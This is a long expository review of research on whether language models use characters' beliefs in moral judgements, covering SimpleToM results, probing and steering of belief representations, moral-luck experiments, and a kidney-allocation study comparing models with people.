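The judgement question is the closest of the three to a moral verdict, but it is not about blame. The story ends before anyone eats the crisps, so Mary has hurt nobody. Gu and colleagues describe a case more like Grace's, in which Alice packs her husband a lunch with contaminated carrots and he dies. They warn that an AI judge with the weakness they found might hold Alice responsible. They use the case only as an illustration and did not ask the models about it.

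### Scores worse than guessing

A model that guessed would get about half of the judgement questions right, and with 1,147 stories its score would rarely be more than three points from 50 per cent. GPT-4o got 15.3 per cent right, so it called an innocent act unreasonable about 85 per cent of the time. It is very unlikely to have scored that low without responding to something in the stories, probably the hidden fact. The reader knows that the crisps are mouldy, and GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary as if she knew it too.

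A simple calculation gives an idea of how common this would have to be. Suppose that a model judges by what the character knows in a share *c* of the stories, judges by what the reader knows in a share *r*, and guesses in the rest. Its score *s* is then

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c* − *r*)/2, so *r* − *c* = 1 − 2*s*.

For GPT-4o, *r* exceeds *c* by 0.69, so it must have based at least 69 per cent of its answers on the reader's knowledge. For GPT-5, the minimum is 20 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, *c* exceeds *r*, and it must have based at least 32 per cent of its answers on the character's knowledge. A real model's answers may not divide neatly into these three habits, but any explanation of GPT-4o's score has to include a strong tendency towards the wrong answer.

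GPT-4o was right about awareness in 95.6 per cent of the stories and wrong about judgement in 84.7 per cent. It must therefore have contradicted itself in at least 80 per cent of the stories, recognising that the character didn't know but still calling the act unreasonable. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives at least 58 per cent.

Some larger models did worse on judgement than small ones. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10.0 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, scored 54.6 per cent. The small model's higher score probably doesn't reflect better judgement. In a third of the stories it predicted the wrong behaviour and then gave the right judgement, as we would expect if it was mostly guessing. The larger model judged Mary's behaviour by the fact that the crisps were mouldy, which she did not know.

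A model can correctly predict what an uninformed person will do and still wrongly judge the action unreasonable. In one story, a sports therapist recommends a recovery cream to an athlete without saying that it contains a banned substance. Models predicted behaviour best in health-care stories like this one, where they usually expected the customer to buy the product, yet they often called the purchase unreasonable. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert in stories about health and drugs.

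### Whether "reasonable" is ambiguous

The judgement scores may instead reflect an ambiguity in the question. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew, or sensible given the facts. Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea in the second sense, and a friend who knew about the mould would tell her not to. A model could therefore answer "not reasonable" in that sense even if it had recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould.

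The question's wording may encourage this reading, because it describes Mary as paying for the crisps and not reporting the mould, as if she had considered both. People don't usually mention that someone failed to report something unless she was in a position to do so.

Gu and colleagues' human data count against this explanation. They collected human answers to all 150 questions about 50 stories, five of each of the ten kinds. They report that people's accuracy remained strong on all three types of question and dropped much less than the models' did. Most readers therefore seem to take "reasonable" to depend on what Mary knew, even with the suggestive wording. The sample has only 50 judgement questions, too few for a precise human score. The human answers still matter because the annotators who vetted the stories had checked what the character would notice and do, but had not been asked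 whether the act was reasonable.

The researchers also tried other wordings on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. One asked whether it was *wrong of* Mary to pay, and another offered a choice between "reasonable" and a word such as "irresponsible". None of the three models exceeded 30 per cent with any wording. This result is stronger evidence than the human sample, because "irresponsible" criticises the person. It would be odd to call Mary irresponsible for an unlucky purchase when she could not see inside the can.

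The models' judgements are also hard to justify on the grounds that the character was negligent. The annotators had rejected stories in which the character would probably have noticed the problem, for instance because a bottle was leaking or a packet was past its date, so even a careful shopper would have bought these crisps.

### A missing comparison

The test has another weakness that is harder to dismiss. The character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer is always "no" to the question about awareness and "reasonable" to the question about the act. A model could get full marks on both by giving those answers without reading the stories.

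This could distort both scores, and so the gap between them. Some models treat characters in such stories as mistaken whether or not they are, as o3-mini did in the results that de Haan and colleagues reproduced, which would raise the awareness score. If a model tends to condemn anything connected with mould, venom or cheating, its judgement score would be lower whether or not it had confused Mary's knowledge with the reader's.

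Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the fact, because a model could judge those correctly just by following the facts. That is true of such a story on its own, but the story would be useful if paired with one in which the character doesn't know. Suppose that in a second version the can is transparent, and Mary sees the mould and buys the crisps to eat anyway. A model that uses her knowledge should change its verdict between the two versions, while a model that responds only to the mould should not.

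Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) report older results from BigToM, a test in which each story has two versions. It asks what a character believes or will do, not whether an act was reasonable. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk for a customer. A colleague then swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. GPT-4 answered both versions correctly for 97 per cent of the stories when asked about the character's belief, and for 79 per cent when asked what the character would do next. The figures were 68 and 34 per cent for Claude 2, and 53 and 17 per cent for GPT-3.5.

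The drop in accuracy from belief to behaviour therefore doesn't come only from using stories in which everyone is ignorant. GPT-3.5 predicted the action correctly in 97 per cent of the stories where the character saw the change, but in only 19 per cent of those where she didn't, so it was mostly predicting from the facts of the story. Testing judgement in the same way would require pairs of stories like the two versions of Mary's.

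### What reminders and reasoning can repair

If a model has recognised that Mary is unaware of something but doesn't use that fact, a reminder should help. Gu and colleagues tried several kinds of help on three strong models from 2024. The simplest was to include the awareness question and the model's own answer in the prompt before the next question. They also tried telling the models to consider everyone's mental state, to think step by step, or to think step by step and pay attention to "what each person is aware or not aware of". The table shows the percentage of judgement questions the models then got right.

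| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| General instruction to consider mental states | 14.9 | 9.9 | 27.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder of the model's own answer | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a hint about awareness | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| The same hint and reasoning, plus the reminder | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

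The reminder only repeated what the model had already worked out, yet it raised Claude's score by nearly 60 points, so Claude could evidently use the belief once reminded of it. GPT-4o and Llama also improved but still did worse than guessing, even though their answers about awareness, now included in the prompt, were almost always right. The reminder worked better for predicting behaviour, where all three models then chose the right action in more than 80 per cent of the stories.

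Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped less than one might expect, and GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests why. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it towards a community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and that the neighbour would therefore be worried about safety, and predicted that he would call animal control. Its reasoning did not address how he could know about the snake. With the hint about awareness, its reasoning included the fact that he did not know about the snake, and it predicted that he would offer to help carry the box.

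Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different kind of mistake in a story about William, who has an infected spider bite on his stomach. A colleague invites him to a beach volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. With the hint, Claude did consider that the colleague might not know about the bite. But it judged that, whether or not the colleague knew, it was unreasonable to expect enthusiasm without allowing for reasons to decline. Claude changed its verdict when the prompt also included its earlier answer that the colleague was unaware of the bite.

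GPT-4o had left the neighbour's ignorance out of its reasoning, whereas Claude had considered the colleague's possible ignorance and found it a poor excuse. Young children who condemn accidents may reason much as Claude did, if Kupfer and colleagues are right. Claude's point about expecting enthusiasm also has some merit, but the answer key does not allow for it. A low score can therefore include a few defensible verdicts, although it is hard to believe that most of GPT-4o's 85 per cent were defensible.

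The near-perfect scores in the last row show that these models could answer the questions, and that the questions have answers that careful reasoning tends to reach. Because the hint points to the one feature of the story that decides the verdict, the scores don't show that the models could judge well without it. Snoswell and colleagues object to tidy moral scenarios for a similar reason. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a colleague behaved badly is unlikely to tell it to consider what the colleague knew, and would have little need for advice if they had already thought of that.

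In weaker models, at least, adding a reminder (a question and its answer) to the prompt can change the verdict for reasons that have little to do with the answer. GPT-3.5 was right about awareness in only 36.5 per cent of the stories, so the reminder usually contained the false statement that the character knew. That should have made the act look worse, but the model's judgement score rose from 29.1 to 53.0. Llama-3.1-8B was right about awareness in 88.1 per cent of the stories, yet its judgement score fell from 54.6 to 27.2.

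Telling a model to play a role made little difference. When Gu and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was a partner in a law firm, its judgement score rose to 32.0, the largest gain from any of the five roles tested. It scored 26.9 when told it was a clinical psychologist.

### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) contrasts two explanations of the gap, both consistent with the results so far. A model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a recognised belief to a prediction or judgement, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it consistently under ordinary conditions. These problems call for different remedies, since better prompts can help a model apply knowledge it already has but cannot supply missing reasoning ability.

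Saxena and colleagues tested three small open models on the SimpleToM stories and on three other sets of questions. Besides the reminder, they tried a worked example (a behaviour question from the same family of stories, with its correct answer). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Behaviour: no help | Behaviour: reminder | Behaviour: worked example | Judgement: no help | Judgement: reminder | Judgement: worked example |
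|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.7 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 85.4 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 26.2 | 34.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 3.1 | 17.6 | 26.8 |

Llama's behaviour score more than doubled with either kind of help, without any change to its parameters. This suggests that Llama already had the ability to predict behaviour but was not using it. The worked example, however, lowered Llama's judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent, and Qwen's by almost 29 points. The example showed the models that uninformed people do the ordinary thing, but not that doing so is reasonable, and Llama and Qwen did not infer this on their own.

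In the most extreme case, GPT-oss-20B answered every question about awareness correctly but only 3.1 per cent of the questions about judgement. The reminder raised its judgement score to 17.6 per cent. A worked example from a *different* family of stories raised it to 42.2 per cent, more than an example from the same family did, while its behaviour score stayed at 73.4 per cent. It is hard to see why a less relevant example should teach the model more about using beliefs. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the example may only have changed which answers the model preferred. Because "reasonable" is always the correct answer, any general drift towards it would look like improved judgement.

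They also trained the models briefly during the test. Before each question, they used one answered question to make three small adjustments to a set of added parameters, and they discarded the adjustments afterwards. Combined with the reminder, this training brought Llama's behaviour score to 69.7 per cent but left its judgement score at 33.7 per cent. Across the three models and all three types of question, training raised scores by 1.3 to 5.5 points over the reminder alone.

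The evidence for a missing capacity comes mainly from another set of questions, about how two characters' mental states change over five scenes. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of correct answers about what the characters believed, felt, intended and did in each scene. Qwen still answered only 42.2 per cent of all the questions correctly, Llama 22.0 and GPT-oss 14.5, where guessing would give about 14. The models had the information about mental states but could not do much with it, at least in that format. Saxena and colleagues caution that a failure under the methods they tried doesn't prove a permanent limit, and that an improvement could occur even if the knowledge wasn't there all along.

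The judgement scores of small models also depend heavily on how the researcher collects the answer. Gu and colleagues asked for the letter of an answer and found 54.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 23.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Saxena and colleagues compared the total probability that the model gave to the text of each answer, and found 26.2 and 74.0 for the same two models. Their method tends to favour shorter answers, which may have helped Qwen because "reasonable" is shorter than "not reasonable", but this cannot explain why Llama did worse. The direction of an effect within one study is more trustworthy than any single score.

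The remedies mostly suggest that the larger models of 2024 were able to use the belief but did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only its own answer to judge most cases correctly, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B needed reasoning and a hint. It is unclear whether models the size of Llama-3.1-8B lack the ability or just do not use it. Neither explanation covers a model that can apply the belief but takes "reasonable" to depend on the facts. To distinguish these possibilities, we need a way to tell whether the belief is active in the network when the model reaches its verdict.

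### Finding beliefs inside a network

When a model reads about Noor, its activations may contain information about what she believes even if its answer ignores it. Researchers look for such information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. It takes a list of activations **x**, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

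*p* = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher trains the weights **w** on examples with known answers, then tests the probe on new ones. If the probe is accurate on the new examples, the activations contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.

Zhu and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They gave it a story about someone like Noor followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They used one probe to predict whether the statement was true according to Noor, and another to predict whether it was true according to an observer who knew everything. Each probe used the output of a single attention head, one of the many components that carry information from one word to another. Probes could predict the observer's belief from heads throughout most of the network. For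 Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

A probe for Noor's belief cannot succeed just by detecting the word "not" in "does not see". If she saw the swap, she believes the statement about oat milk is false, and if she didn't, she believes it is true. For the statement about almond milk, the answers are reversed. The correct answer therefore depends on both what she saw and what the statement claims, and neither helps predict it alone. The probe is a weighted sum, which cannot combine two separate signals in this way, so the network must already have done so for the probe to succeed.

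Zhu and colleagues describe the observer's view as the model's own belief, in contrast to Noor's. The label is convenient, but the probe detects only whether a statement agrees with the story. This finding still offers a possible explanation for the errors about Mary. If most of the network reflects the facts and only a small part reflects what a character believes, the model may rely on the facts unless something in the prompt makes it use the smaller part.

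A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe has found. A thermometer on an engine tells us how hot it is, although the engine would run the same without the reading. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to see whether the answers change. For each of the selected heads they replaced **x** with

**x** + ασ**θ**,

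where **θ** is the direction, σ now stands for how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. The direction that worked best came from a probe trained on both views at once, and it pointed towards "true for the character, false for the observer".

Steering in this direction raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 33 to 66 per cent, while steering in random directions left it at 33. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent, but the share of stories where the model got both versions right still rose from 31 to 58 per cent. In DeepSeek-7B, another small model, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek-7B more likely to say that a character was mistaken.

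The most important result for the gap comes from a test in which Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found with questions about beliefs while Mistral predicted what a character would do. Its accuracy in the false-belief stories rose from 30 to 40 per cent, and the share of stories where it got both versions right rose from 26 to 33 per cent. The direction therefore had some effect on predictions of behaviour, but a much weaker one than on answers about beliefs, and most of the predictions about mistaken characters were still wrong.

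### How a model keeps track of who believes what

Probes and steering show that information about a belief is present and can affect an answer, but they reveal little about how the network gets that information from the story to the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the stories it used, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and one may or may not see what the other does.

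The network first gives the characters, containers and drinks internal labels that record the order in which they appear. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that go with it. For example, if Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, the word "beer" carries the labels for the first character and the first container. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the network uses the labels of "Bob" and "bottle" to find the matching place in the story and retrieves the drink's label. It then uses that label to retrieve the word "beer".

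Prakash and colleagues call each such step a lookback, because the network stores a piece of information at one place in the text and retrieves it when a later word requires it. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, an additional lookback adds Carla's actions to the information about Bob. They tested this account by copying activations from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

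This procedure follows beliefs and does more than link the word "thought" to a verdict. But it is narrow: the stories state who can see whom and the questions ask directly what a character believes, neither of which is true of Mary's story. One possible explanation of her case is that a question about a belief starts the search for that belief, while "Was that reasonable?" doesn't. The reminder would then help by placing the result of the search next to the question about reasonableness. The lookback experiments don't test this idea, because none of their questions asks for a judgement.

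In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether models use one mechanism for several social tasks or a separate one for each. They compared theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. Human brains seem to use some of the same regions for both.

In 48 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks and accuracy on pragmatic tasks correlated at 0.68. Models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, so this alone proves little. But theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than tests of general language ability did, after allowing for each model's size and type of training. The evidence is still indirect. The models come from only seven families, and a general skill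 at answering multiple-choice questions about people could produce the same pattern.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore used a method borrowed from brain imaging. They compared a model's activations as it read stories that require theory of mind and similar stories that don't, and picked out the units that differed most. One of their four sets of stories deals with moral intent and is modelled on the stories that Young, Cushman and colleagues used in 2007, which are the same kind as Grace's. They describe their overall evidence as suggestive of shared mechanisms. If that is right, models use information about a person's mind for more than answering questions about beliefs, as the optimistic view requires. But a network could reuse its mechanism to understand hints without also using it to excuse accidents.

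### An experiment that would settle it

To show that a model's verdict depends on a belief it has recognised, an experimenter has to change the model's internal representation of that belief and measure the verdict. Zhu and colleagues altered a belief representation, but their three tasks covered only beliefs and actions, not whether anyone had done wrong. Researchers have taken both steps with people, disrupting a brain region involved in theory of mind and recording moral judgements.

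For a language model, the experiment could use the four Grace stories, rewritten so that the reader has to infer her belief. The experimenter would first use stories with no moral content, such as Noor's, to find the direction in the model's activations that represents a character's belief. Using these stories makes it less likely that the direction represents guilt or danger instead. The experimenter would then give the model the story of the accidental poisoning and steer its activations towards Grace believing that the powder is poison. The text, including the friend's death, would stay the same.

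After that, the model would answer two questions in separate runs: whether Grace knew, and how much blame she deserves. The first checks that steering has worked. The second gives the result, which we can express as a fraction of the normal effect of belief:

*U* = (blame after steering − blame for the accident) / (blame for the intentional killing − blame for the accident).

Suppose a model gave the same ratings as Young and Saxe's participants, 2.1 for the accident and 3.7 for the intentional killing. If steering raised its rating for the accident to 3.7, *U* would be 1, and the belief representation would account for the whole difference. If steering led the model to answer that Grace knew about the poison but left its rating at 2.1, *U* would be 0, and the rating would depend on something other than the belief it attributes to Grace, such as the wording of the story.

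Steering can also make a model harsher in general, so the experimenter would need to run it in reverse. Steering the attempted poisoning towards an innocent belief should lower the blame, and steering in a random direction at the same strength should neither raise nor lower it. It would also help to ask about wrongness and punishment separately. In people, a change of belief affects both judgements, while the outcome matters mainly for punishment. A model that had learned the human pattern should therefore change both judgements when its belief about Grace changes and the death does not.

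## How models weigh intent, outcome and carelessness

A model that recognises Grace's belief and uses it in its judgement can still give it more or less weight when she causes harm she did not expect, or expects harm and causes none. The four Grace cases test this by varying both the belief and the outcome. Most experiments on models vary only one of these, or some related feature of the act, so we have to combine results from several kinds of story to see how models weigh the two.

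### Means, side effects and harms that would have happened anyway

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much weight models give to different features of an act. It used 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, and 25 people gave a yes-or-no answer to each one. For 144 of the stories, the question was whether someone or something caused an outcome, and for the other 62 it was whether an act was morally permissible.

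Two experts then marked the factors in each story. For the causal stories, these included whether the agent knew what was happening, whether an event was abnormal, and whether it broke a rule or was merely unusual. For the moral stories, they included whether the harm was a means to something good or a side effect of it, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether it required personal force. In one dilemma, a teenager will die whatever the agent does, his death is the means of saving others, and causing it takes personal force.

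The influence of a factor is the difference between two averages:

Δ = average P(yes) in stories with the attribute − average P(yes) in stories with its opposite.

P(yes) is the share of people who answered yes or, for a model, the probability that it answers yes. In a hypothetical example, if people permitted unavoidable harms 60 per cent of the time and avoidable harms 45 per cent of the time, Δ for unavoidability would be 0.15.

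GPT-4 agreed with people more often than the other models did. Nie and colleagues sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and GPT-4 matched the human category in only 42 per cent of the 62 moral stories. Calling every story ambiguous would have matched 47 per cent, because people were divided over 29 of the stories. GPT-4 did better where people mostly agreed. Given one act that most people permitted and one that most rejected, it would rank the two correctly about 74 per cent of the time.

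The models also gave the factors different weights. People generally find harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this preference. GPT-4, ChatGPT and the first version of Claude were much more likely than other models to judge a harm permissible if it would have happened anyway. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people in judging harm by personal force less permissible.

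Models could often identify these factors even though they weighed them differently. An older OpenAI model identified the moral factors correctly 71 per cent of the time when given a few labelled examples. Nie and colleagues read a small set of explanations, in which the larger models seemed to follow the same principle whatever the circumstances. They usually preferred to do nothing, even when acting would have saved more people.

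These results provide little evidence about beliefs, because the experts marked awareness only in the causal stories. The method also cannot separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. If the stories about side effects happen to involve less personal force, Δ combines the influence of both factors.

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, avoided this by writing matched versions of each story. In one story, an architect can renovate a park, which will close it to the neighbourhood for a while. The closure is either a means of improving the park or a side effect, and it either depends on the architect or will happen anyway because of a city order. The architect either does the work or fails to stop a colleague from doing it. Combining these three variables gives eight versions of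 each story.

GPT-4 produced 50 such scenarios by filling in a template. For ten of them, all with mild harms, 100 people and two models rated how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm. People rated harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. The estimated differences in permissibility were small, at 0.09 for means versus side effects and 0.24 for avoidable versus unavoidable harm. The corresponding differences for intention were 0.19 and 0.33. People did not judge harmful acts more harshly than failures to prevent harm, contrary to what Fränken and colleagues expected.

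GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed much the same pattern. GPT-4 had shown no clear preference for side effects in the published dilemmas, but it did respond to the distinction between means and side effects when the rest of the story stayed the same. This may have required little understanding, since phrases such as "As a means to" mark the condition in the stories. When GPT-4 had to write the means and side-effect versions together, it could not reliably keep them distinct.

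The two models' permissibility ratings also correlated less strongly with their intention ratings than people's did. The models often declined to judge whether the harm was intended, or gave the lowest possible rating, which left little variation in the intention ratings for detecting a correlation. GPT-4 was similarly cautious about judging what Lisa knew when she insulted her friend's curtains.

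Newer models still respond to how a harm comes about. *CORDA* (2026) reports that models are more willing to follow a specified moral hierarchy when the harm is indirect, such as diverting a trolley with a lever, than when they would have to approve a more direct harm in a transplant case. People make a similar distinction, but *CORDA* suggests that safety training may have taught models to avoid anything that resembles direct harm. If so, their similarity to people would not show that they weigh the agent's intention.

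### When only the outcome changes

Suppose John and Paul drive home equally drunk. John injures a pedestrian and Paul gets home without incident. They knew the same things and took the same risk, so any difference in blame is due to the outcome.

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested models with two experiments on such cases that Kneer and Skoczeń had run with people. The models were GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b, all long since superseded. In each run of the first experiment, the model estimated how likely a bad outcome was and was then told whether the outcome was bad or neutral. It then estimated the probability again, judged how far the agent had reason to expect harm, and rated the agent's recklessness, negligence, blame and deserved punishment.

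Almeida and colleagues measured the influence of the outcome with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings in the two conditions divided by the standard deviation. In people, the largest effect of a bad outcome was 0.83. In GPT-4, Claude and Llama, the effects on all six ratings ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini's results are less informative because only 28 of its 100 runs gave valid answers.

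The three models rated the same conduct as more reckless and more negligent when it ended badly, although both ratings should depend only on the situation before anyone is hurt. People's negligence ratings also rose, but by less.

The models revised their estimates of the risk even though their original estimates were still in the prompt. So if researchers applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula by removing the end of a story before asking a model for probabilities, they would also have to calculate the verdict from those probabilities, rather than restore the ending and ask the model for its own verdict.

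In the second experiment, people and models saw both outcomes before they answered. People now treated the two cases much more alike. The outcome had an effect of at most 0.26 on their ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence, but still had a larger effect on blame and punishment. The table gives the effects for Claude 2.1.

| Rating | Effect of a bad outcome when Claude saw one outcome (*d*) | Effect when it saw both (*d*) |
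|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Seeing both outcomes made Claude's findings about the agent's state of mind more consistent, but its ratings of blame and punishment less so. The effect was stronger in GPT-4, whose ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed reliably between the two cases. It still assigned more blame and punishment to the agent whose act ended badly, which inferred carelessness cannot easily explain. We would expect this pattern if outcomes affect blame by a separate route, as in Cushman's two-process theory. Llama 2 changed in the opposite direction from humans, with larger effects on most ratings when it saw both outcomes.

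These experiments are good evidence that the main models of 2023 were subject to moral luck, and probably more so than people. They do not show how much weight the models gave to outcome compared with belief, because the agent's belief was the same in every case. The models also had to answer without explaining themselves, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

### Unusually uniform answers

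The values of *d* exaggerate how much more the outcome influenced models than people. The same difference between ratings gives a larger *d* when the standard deviation is smaller, and models' answers varied less on average than people's in seven of the eight experiments that Almeida and colleagues ran. In the first experiment of the drunk-driving type, the average standard deviation was 0.88 for models and 1.62 for people, a difference that would by itself make a typical effect about 1.8 times as large. Claude's largest effect was about seven times the largest human one. The spread on that question may have been well below the average, but separate tests on the ratings themselves also found that the outcome affected models and people differently.

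When GPT-4 saw both outcomes, it put the objective probability of harm at 50 per cent for both cases in all 99 valid runs. In Knobe's side-effect story, three of the four models gave the same answer about intention in every run of a given condition.

Another experiment varied an agent's reason for deceiving someone. In one story, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that he has just been killed. In one version the doctor lies to avoid the trouble of comforting her, and in another he lies to let her die peacefully. GPT-4 called the first deception forbidden and the second permissible on every run. Most people agreed, but between 10 and 40 per cent of their answers, depending on the story, differed from the expected one. The versions also differ in whether the woman would want to know the truth, so GPT-4 may have responded to that instead of the doctor's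 motive.

This uniformity matters to anyone who uses a model to estimate public opinion, because GPT-4 could give the same answer every time to a question on which two in five people disagree with it.

### Chance failures and later decisions

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), a study of 11 models, most of them released in the second half of 2026, gives some indication of whether current models still read too much into outcomes. The models only choose between two software tools. The study did not test blame, and nobody in it does wrong or suffers harm, but the choice raises the same problem of separating a good decision from a bad result.

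The model reads a log of hundreds of past runs, in which one tool succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. It then reads about a new run in which an agent chose the better tool, which happened to fail. The model writes a lesson for future runs. A new session of the same model receives the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and picks a tool for the next run. The gap between the tools is large enough that one more failure should not change the choice.

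With the lesson in the prompt, models picked the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. They did so only 0.4 per cent of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, although they still knew about the failure. To isolate the contribution of the lesson, Nakayashiki calculated

(*F*ₗ − *S*ₗ) − (*F*ₙ − *S*ₙ),

where *F* and *S* are the rates of choosing the worse tool after a failure and after a success, the subscript *l* stands for the matching lesson and *n* for the irrelevant note. The result was 0.112. It fell to 0.042 when the log stated that failures were independent of each other, and rose to 0.181 when it did not. In the second case, avoiding the tool is less clearly a mistake, since a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault.

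Nakayashiki found the effect in Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and three Claude 5.5 models it was below 0.10, though not necessarily zero. Luck also had this effect in only one direction, since the lesson written when the worse tool happened to succeed had almost no measurable effect of this kind.

Nakayashiki also added three sentences to the instructions for writing a lesson, telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome. The rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure fell to 7.5 per cent. It fell further, to 3.1 per cent, when the instructions were the same after successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change. Similar instructions are worth trying in moral stories, but success with tools does not show that they would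 reduce moral luck, since current models might handle reliability statistics well and still blame John more than Paul.

### Responsibility without its usual consequences

More direct evidence about responsibility in current models comes from medicine. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 19 configurations.

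In the main stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, used drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. The questions cover whether Patient B is responsible for the behaviour, for the illness, and for being denied the kidney. Chan and colleagues had asked people the same questions in 2024.

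People rated responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. Models that reasoned first also gave ratings close to people's for the illness and the denial of care, while models that did not reason gave lower ones. Both people and models held Patient B less responsible for the illness and the denial if he had given up the harmful behaviour after his diagnosis.

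The agreement did not extend to who should get the kidney. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of Patient A.

| | Kidney goes to Patient A |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6 |
| Models without reasoning | 24.7 |
| Models with reasoning | 9.4 |

Most model configurations chose at random between the patients in nearly every run. Models rated deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with people's average of 3.9. Llama-4-Scout, however, almost always chose Patient A. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 3.2 per cent for people.

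Hosseini and colleagues tested several other explanations. Models still preferred to randomise when the researchers reworded the option, for example as "flip a coin", and when they asked the kidney question on its own. Stories about lung cancer and hip replacement gave similar results, though there were no human answers for comparison. Models gave Patient A the treatment in 12 per cent of lung cases and 23 per cent of hip cases. In the hip story, smoking makes recovery harder but does not cause the illness, so models had a medical reason to consider smoking.

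Most answers from models that rated Patient B highly responsible but randomised anyway mentioned his responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. GPT-4o's mistake about the snake in the toolbox was different, as its reasoning never mentioned the neighbour's ignorance. If the written reasoning is accurate, the models that randomised recognised Patient B's responsibility but gave it no weight in the decision.

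Hosseini and colleagues interpret the gap as a stable commitment to fair procedure and doubt that post-training fully explains it. They point out that the models called the alternative unfair and that reasoning did not reduce the gap. But training a model to avoid discrimination might well produce both results. So the study gives good evidence that the preference is consistent, and much weaker evidence about where it came from.

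Refusing to use responsibility in this way is not obviously an error. Many people who think a smoker is responsible for his illness would still object to a doctor who held it against him, and nearly a third of the human participants did not choose Patient A. But a model's rating of responsibility is poor evidence of what it will recommend, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that a doctor who agrees with the rating may wrongly expect to agree with the treatment recommendation too.

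### What a person knew and what he could have known

Another part of the study varies what Patient B knew, which makes it the closest available test of how current models weigh a person's beliefs. In one version, he knew that his behaviour could damage his kidneys. In a second, he did not know but could easily have found out, and most people around him knew. In a third, he did not know and had no easy way to find out, and the people around him did not know either.

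People's ratings hardly changed across the three versions. Models gave similar ratings in the first two but assigned much less responsibility and fault in the third. Models without reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A 37.4 per cent of the time when Patient B knew the risk, but 12.6 per cent of the time when he could not easily have known.

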